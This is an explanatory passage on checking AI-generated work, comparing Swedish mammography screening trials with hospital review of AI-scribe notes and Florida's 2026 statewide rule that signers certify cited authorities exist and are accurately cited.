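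MASAI had no group in which AI decided alone, so its results can't be used for the strict test of complementarity. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to allowing that test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance, but AI alone was clearly not much worse than two radiologists.

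The AI in MASAI, however, assigned risk scores to images and did not draft text that a radiologist could sign without editing. If a score was wrong, the radiologist could still read the original image, whereas an AI scribe's draft may be the only record left. The researchers could also use biopsies and a cancer registry to check the results, and hospitals have nothing equivalent for checking their notes.

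The trial's success therefore doesn't show that hospitals can cut back on reading AI drafts, but they could use the researchers' methods for arranging and testing review. The researchers assigned the second reader to the riskiest cases, had people look before seeing the AI's marks, and counted the missed cases years later. A hospital could try this by sending a second reader the drafts that came from poor audio or include several medication changes, along with the recordings. It would also have to check a random sample of the other notes to find out what its risk score had missed.

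### Rules that require checking

Courts have mostly responded to invented citations with rules. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had told lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these local orders with one statewide rule. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI helped to write it.

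The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. A court can punish a false citation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Florida's courts may no longer require separate disclosures or certificates about AI. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since an invented case does the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote it. But opponents and judges lose a hint about which briefs to check most closely.

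Signers represent only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" that there are good grounds for a document, but the new promise about authorities has no such limit. A partner who trusted a careful paralegal could therefore still be in breach, which gives her a good reason to check the cases herself.

The rule is likely to work best on invented cases. People may disagree about whether "accurately cited" also covers a real case that does not support the argument, and the new wording does not cover authorities the brief leaves out.

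Medicine relies more on guidance about responsibility, such as the English health service's reminder to general practitioners about liability. Liability gives doctors a reason to check AI-generated documents, but it doesn't give them more time to do so or ensure that the recording is kept.

The Florida court pointed to the risks of AI but cited no evidence that certificates reduce errors, and the English guidance gives no measurement of its effect on signed notes. Some Florida circuits required certificates before June 2026 and others did not, so researchers could check a random sample of old filings from both and compare how many contained false citations. They would need to check the filings themselves rather than count sanctions, since the new rule could increase sanctions simply by making it easier to punish people.

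Hospitals could run a better test by introducing a review rule in randomly chosen clinics and comparing samples of signed notes with their recordings, if they kept the recordings long enough.
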